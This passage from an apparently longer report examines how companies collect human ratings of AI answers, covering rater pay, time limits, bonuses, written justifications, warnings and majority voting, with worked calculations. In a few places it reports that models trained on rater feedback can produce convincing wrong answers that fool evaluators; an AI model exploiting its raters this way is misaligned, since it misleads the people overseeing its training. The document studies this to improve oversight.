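A rater's ability is not fixed, however. In Beck and colleagues' task, someone who knew the rules for reporting emissions could have checked the BlackBerry figure in under a minute, and a bonus for that person might well have been worthwhile. For the others, the money would have been better spent on training, more time or an expert's opinion on the few tables that needed one. Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that some people only judge whether a figure is correct and others supply the right one. That removes the reason to let an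 error pass, but it does not help people recognise errors they lack the knowledge to find.

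## Which of these methods could be used when collecting human feedback for AI

A company using these methods would have to fit them into raters' existing pay, instructions and time limits. Some of these resemble the conditions in the experiments, and others work against them.

### How companies collect ratings now

AI companies often hire raters through other firms. Anthropic works with data platforms whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make its models misbehave, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document it published about the model), as quoted by ConductAtlas. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip maker NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons between AI answers. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Raters needed a relevant degree to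 judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report on GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI output for Google. GlobalLogic divides its raters into generalists and "super raters", who include teachers, writers and some people with doctorates.

Hourly pay ranges from an average of $8.23 for the online workers who compared pairs of answers for *PlaylistEval* (2026) to $250 for the subject experts who judged answers for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025). Mercor, a company that finds professionals for AI developers, says simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, the average AI trainer earns $31 and its own experts earn $111, according to the Swedish Dagens PS article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

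NVIDIA's raters saw a prompt and two answers. They marked each answer on five scales, such as correctness and clarity, and then chose between the answers on a six-step scale or said that neither was valid. They also had to explain their overall mark for each answer in 50 to 250 words, and their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine but not another AI system. Wang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to lean towards the shorter answer if the two seemed equal.

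Many raters have to work quickly. In 2025 AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of these, 69% had to meet target times for their tasks, and more than half of those with targets thought the times were often too short for accurate work. One described receiving five minutes' pay to check videos that could last three hours. The union recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer, and some respondents did data work other than rating. Well-paid specialists also report time pressure. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert says a client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay when she ran over.

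Raters are already held accountable, but they often don't know what they are judged on. In the union's survey, 86% found the criteria for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear, and 31% had been suspended at some point. Some workers said nobody explained why a task had been rejected. Companies also check raters against each other and against questions with known answers. In *PlaylistEval*, a tenth of the items were trivial questions, and the researchers discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed one.

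People no longer supply all the feedback. Developers can check mathematics and code automatically, but Wang and colleagues note that developers still want human judgement for work such as stories, which can't be marked by rule. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic trained that model on a mixture of human and AI feedback, in unclear proportions. Google told the Guardian that its raters' judgements help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models."

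Many of the people who remain do longer and more specialised work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about Mercor's workers, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what an ideal answer must contain. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. An AI judge can apply such a list to any number of answers, so a mistake in the list may spread further than a mistaken rating of a single answer.

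### The rating format decides what scepticism can change

A method that only makes raters more sceptical changes accept-or-reject ratings but, in the bell-curve picture, leaves a choice between two answers unchanged.

The same picture gives the chance that a rater chooses correctly. The difference in convincingness between a correct answer and a wrong one follows a bell curve with mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The rater picks the correct answer whenever this difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

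Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a value. At a d′ of 1.1 this is Φ(0.78), or about 78%. At 1.7 it is Φ(1.20), or just under 89%. The threshold does not appear in the formula, so a company that collects only choices between two answers gains nothing from raters who are merely harder to please.

Real tasks mix the two formats. NVIDIA's raters could mark a pair as having no valid answer, and Wang and colleagues dropped the pair from the data if even one rater did so. The invented rater who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would reject both answers in 12% of pairs with one of each (20% × 60%). If a warning raised her threshold for accepting an answer by 0.38 standard deviations, the average effect in Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis, she would reject both in about 24%. Wang and colleagues reserved the mark for very bad answers, so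 the real loss would be smaller, but some usable comparisons would still be lost.

Raters may also become more sceptical of some answers than of others. A notice that AI systems can sound confident when they are wrong might make raters distrust the more polished answer in particular, which would change their choices between answers. This would help if the polished answer was usually the wrong one and do harm otherwise.

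When a rater must choose between two wrong answers, she still rewards one of them, probably the more convincing, and her choice doesn't record that it was wrong. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, experts first judged whether each of two answers was correct and then which was better. This takes more time, but it records both correctness and preference.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing between two pieces of work with scoring each against detailed criteria. For each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers chose between pairs and also scored the work against criteria written by legal experts. They chose the version intended to be better 67% of the time, but scored it higher only 54% of the time. Scoring also took more than twice as long.

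Part of the reason may be that raters use marks differently. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, which makes pooled ratings ambiguous. A lenient and a strict rater who agree about which of two answers is better may still give them different marks. But the lower-quality legal work in *JudgmentBench* came from a change of prompt. The lawyers' choices might have been less reliable if a model had been trained to make the worse version persuasive.

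In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), AI judges compared recorded speech in pairs or scored each recording separately. Irrelevant differences, such as loudness, often had little effect on the separate scores but a clear effect on the choices between pairs. If people behave the same way, comparing answers side by side may also make differences in length or fluency more decisive.

### Giving raters a stake

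The simplest way to make answers matter to raters is to ask them about subjects from their own work. Companies already do this to some extent when they hire lawyers to judge legal answers and engineers to judge code, but the benefit is mostly that these raters are better able to judge the answers. A lawyer who rates an answer to a stranger's contract question knows what a good answer looks like, but she won't be bound by the contract. To have a stake like the one in the exam experiment, she would need to judge an answer that she was going to use.

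Users of an AI system have a real interest in getting good advice, so the company does not have to invent a story to give them one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) concerns models that learn from users' own choices between two answers. But people often ask because they do not know the answer. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, people who were unsure of their own answer accepted wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A personal stake cannot help them much if they have nothing to check the advice against.

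Professionals who submit problems they have already solved would have both a stake in the answer and the knowledge to judge it. An accountant could submit last year's difficult tax case and compare the answers with what the tax office eventually accepted. Confidentiality would rule out many such cases. Wang and colleagues removed prompts containing personal information and excluded requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, where wrong answers do the most damage. Experts may also defend their own way of doing things, as Johnson and Eagly suspected students did when they trusted their experience of exams over any argument.

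Expert time is expensive. Workers in *PlaylistEval* took a median of 7 to 11 minutes. A ten-minute comparison costs $2.50 with a rater paid $15 an hour and $18.50 with a Mercor expert paid $111 an hour. The extra cost is worthwhile for questions that a general rater cannot judge at all, but hardly for choosing between two birthday poems.

Some companies give experts a stake in finding the AI wrong. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write problems hard enough to make the model fail and then correct its answer. A worker in the union's survey described a similar task that paid only if the worker made the AI fail within two hours, which gives people a reason to call a correct answer wrong.

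Bonuses on items with known answers are easier to arrange. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 90 online raters could earn a bonus by answering all the hidden test questions correctly. For half the raters, the test questions were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, and for the other half, the text stated which response to select. In both groups, raters who passed were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed. The ordinary comparisons separated good raters from poor ones better than the stated instructions did.

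This evidence comes from people doing a rater's job, but it mainly shows that test questions can identify careful raters. Both groups could earn a bonus, so comparing them does not show that money made anyone more careful. Beck and colleagues did compare people with and without a bonus, and found no gain in accuracy among workers who checked emissions figures.

A company also learns little about any one rater from a small number of test questions. The experiment used two. A rater who chooses correctly 78% of the time would get both right 61% of the time, compared with 52% for a rater who is correct 72% of the time and 25% for someone who guesses. To measure a rater's accuracy to within about six percentage points, a company needs about 200 questions with known answers. If a tenth of the items are tests, the rater has to complete 2,000 comparisons, which would take more than 300 hours at ten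 minutes each.

The tests must also contain the kinds of errors that raters need to catch. The trivial questions in *PlaylistEval* catch people who are not reading, but they cannot show whether a careful reader would notice an invented quotation. A company could plant such errors in otherwise good answers or reuse questions that specialists have settled, but both take skilled work. It would also have to replace the test questions often, because raters who share advice online may learn to recognise them.

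### Making raters answer for their judgements

Written justifications are already common, so a company could change how it asks for them at little cost. NVIDIA's guidelines put the ratings and the choice first and the explanations afterwards. To keep the format uniform, Wang and colleagues required the explanation of the choice to open with a sentence naming the better answer. Asking for explanations after the choice invites raters to defend what they chose, the defensive bolstering that Tetlock and colleagues found in 1989. Asking for a short note on each answer before the choice might avoid this.

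*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) addresses the same worry in the opposite way. Listeners compared two synthetic voices, and the software locked their overall choice before they gave detailed ratings, so that they could not invent reasons first and then choose to match. This suits questions of taste, where researchers want to measure the first impression. A first impression may miss things that determine whether a legal answer is correct, so writing notes before choosing seems better there.

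The method works as it did in Tetlock's experiments only if the reviewer's opinion stays hidden, and detailed guidelines reveal a good deal of it. The NVIDIA data may show this happening. Raters managed by Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those managed by Translated gave many more hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. Another possible explanation they give is that the prompts given to Translated's raters were easier and the answers differed less. If the first explanation is right, the data reflect the vendor's preferences as well as the raters'.

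Checking raters against each other creates similar pressure. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. If only one rater noticed a false claim, her rating would be dropped, though nothing suggests she lost pay for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's in 2022. Anthropic's researchers banned a few people for very poor work but did not otherwise filter raters by agreement. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. That policy leaves more noise in the data but gives raters less reason to guess what the others think.

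Outcome review works only for the test items, because it needs a known answer. For all other items, a reviewer can only ask how the rater checked the AI's answer, and raters may then learn to write "contains incorrect information" because reviewers like to see it.

Asking raters for evidence would make such empty phrases harder to use. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), online workers judged the truth of statements, chose a web page as a source and wrote a justification. In two of the four batches, justifications copied from the chosen page were more common where workers' judgements were close to the experts'. The differences were small, and may exist only because careful people copy more. But a reviewer can check a quotation against its source in seconds, which is not possible with a rater's report that she read carefully. Quotations will not reveal that an answer has cherry-picked its evidence.

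*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert monitoring also works poorly for preferences, because raters differ for legitimate reasons and the trained model's performance is only a noisy sign of how good the ratings were. It proposes checking whether each rater's own judgements are consistent and basing bonuses on that. This would catch people who click at random, but a rater who always prefers the longer answer would still earn the bonus for being consistent.

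The reviewer must also know enough about the subject. A business specialist in the union's survey described having an answer marked down by someone without that expertise, and said that managers responded to appeals by advising workers to do more tasks to raise their average. Lerner and Tetlock would expect workers to do little careful thinking under such a reviewer.

The cost depends mostly on who reviews the ratings. If an expert paid $111 an hour rechecks one comparison in twenty and takes ten minutes each time, review adds about 93 cents to each $2.50 comparison. Two minutes of notes add 50 cents. The company would also have to pay raters for the extra time, or they would in effect be held accountable for speed instead of accuracy. Writing notes may also make ratings worse when the answer is padded, because of the dilution effect.

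### Warning raters

A general notice is easy to add. A four-sentence warning tested by Orchinik and Rand roughly halved a chatbot's influence on political opinions, though other warnings had little effect on belief in conspiracy theories or on the choice of a book. A general notice may only make raters more sceptical. A notice that lists common errors, such as invented quotations or expired rules, would give them specific things to check, which makes it closer to training.

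The practical problem is that a rater who completes 50 comparisons a week would see the notice 2,500 times in 50 weeks. She would probably stop reading it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr feared people would with their own warning. Asking her to spend a minute outlining a correct answer before she sees the AI system's would cost 25 cents per comparison at $15 an hour. She would have to write something new each time, so she could not skip this step as she can skip a notice.

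A company might also tell raters what share of the answers is wrong. This gives them real information, and the signal-detection model shows what a sensible rater would do with it. She gets the most judgements right if she accepts an answer only when it is more likely to be correct than wrong. That places her threshold at a distance of

ln(share wrong / share correct) / d′

above the midpoint between the two bell curves. The distance is negative when most answers are correct, so the threshold then lies below the midpoint. The table applies this to the same invented rater, whose d′ is 1.1.

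| Stated share of correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements right | Judgements right before she knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 76% | 82% | 76% |
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 71% | 70% |
| 20% | 24% | 3% | 82% | 64% |

When four answers in five are correct, and the rater is told so, she can improve her overall accuracy by accepting nearly everything. She then lets through 76% of the wrong answers, up from 40%. Telling raters the true share of correct answers would therefore make them worse at finding the remaining errors. A company that wants those errors found could pay more for a caught error than for a correct acceptance. This would move the threshold for accepting an answer back up, but raters would also reject more good answers.

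Real raters would follow the formula only roughly. A company also rarely knows the share in new data, and has to estimate it from items with known answers. The share changes with every new version of the model.

### One careful rater or several

Three raters can outvote one mistake. If each picks the correct answer with probability p and they judge independently, the majority is right with probability

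3p² − 2p³

which counts the cases in which two or all three are right. At p = 78% the majority is right 88% of the time. But people evaluating a text in the 1980 study by Petty, Harkins and Williams scrutinised it less when they believed that many others were judging it too. If shared responsibility lowered each rater to 72%, the majority would be right 81% of the time. That is still better than one careful rater at 78%, although it costs three times as much. Each rater would have to fall to about 70% before the three together did no better than she does alone.

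The 72% is an assumption, since the 1980 study measured attitudes to strong and weak arguments, not correct choices. A company can limit the loss by telling raters, truthfully, that someone reviews each person's ratings separately. It could also make each rater solely responsible for one part of the task, such as the facts or the reasoning. Telling a rater that she is the only judge would be dishonest if two others see the same item.

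The assumption that raters make mistakes independently is more doubtful. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), AI-written reasons changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. If one such argument is convincing enough, it will mislead all three raters in the same direction. Raters who consult the same AI system would also share its mistakes. NVIDIA forbade raters to do this, but a super rater at GlobalLogic said managers had told raters to ask Google's Gemini when they did not know something.

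Suppose some pairs fool every rater, and the raters judge the rest independently. The table varies the share of pairs that fool everyone while keeping each rater's overall accuracy at 78%.

| Pairs that fool every rater | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 88% | 93% |
| 10% | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| 15% | 78% | 83% | 85% |
| 22% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

However many raters a company uses, the majority will be wrong on pairs that fool everyone. The company also cannot find these pairs by looking for disagreement, because raters agree on them. Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which raters disagreed widely, which would have left these errors in. Yang and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface features.

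A majority can even do worse than one person. After a model was trained with one of the reward models that Wen and colleagues used, evaluators accepted about 65% of its wrong answers on the question-answering task. If three independent evaluators each had that rate, a majority vote would accept about 72% of wrong answers, because each evaluator is more likely to be fooled than not. A company would then do better with one person who can find the error, or with a rule that sends the answer to a specialist after a single well-supported objection.

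The money for extra raters could instead pay for more careful judging by one. A rater on $15 an hour could spend ten minutes on each comparison, plus one minute outlining a correct answer and two minutes writing notes. With an expert checking one comparison in twenty, this would cost about $4.20 per comparison, against $7.50 for three raters. The single rater's d′ would have to rise from 1.1 to about 1.6 to match the 88% accuracy of three independent raters. The experiments don't show that the extra steps would achieve this, but three raters may not reach 88% either if they make the same mistakes, as the table of shared errors shows.

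The last column of the next table shows what researchers have tested on raters and what is only inferred from other settings or from the calculations above.

| Method | Feasibility and cost | Expected effect | Main side effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judge problems from their own work | High pay, and confidentiality rules out many cases | Better discrimination, largely through knowledge | They defend their usual approach | Inferred from student experiments |
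| Users judge answers to their own questions | Cheap | More scrutiny, but often too little knowledge | Convincing wrong answers win | Inferred from student experiments and conversations with AI advisers |
| Bonus on items with known answers | Moderate cost, and tests need replacing | Identifies careful raters, with no clear gain in accuracy | Raters learn to spot the tests | Tested with raters, and with workers checking AI output |
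| Notes on both answers for a reviewer of unknown opinion | About a fifth more time, plus review | Better discrimination if the rater can find the error | Padding gains weight, and the reviewer's views become known | Inferred from student experiments |
| Process review | Works without known answers | Uncertain | Explanations written to please | Inferred from laboratory tasks and forecasters |
| Outcome review | Needs known answers | Better judgement if feedback is quick | Raters copy the expected answer | Inferred from forecasters |
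| Sole responsibility | Cheaper than several raters | More scrutiny | Nobody outvotes her mistakes | Inferred from one laboratory study |
| General warning | Almost free | Higher threshold, with little effect on choices between two answers | Good answers rejected, and raters stop reading it | Inferred from persuasion experiments |
| Stated share of wrong answers | Needs an estimate that stays current | Threshold moves to match the share | More errors accepted when most answers are correct | Inferred by calculation |
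| Choice between two answers | Less than half the time of detailed scoring | Better ordering by quality | One of two wrong answers still wins | Tested with lawyers as raters |
| Three raters for each item | Three times the cost | 88% right instead of 78%, if independent | Less effort from each, and shared errors remain | Inferred by calculation |
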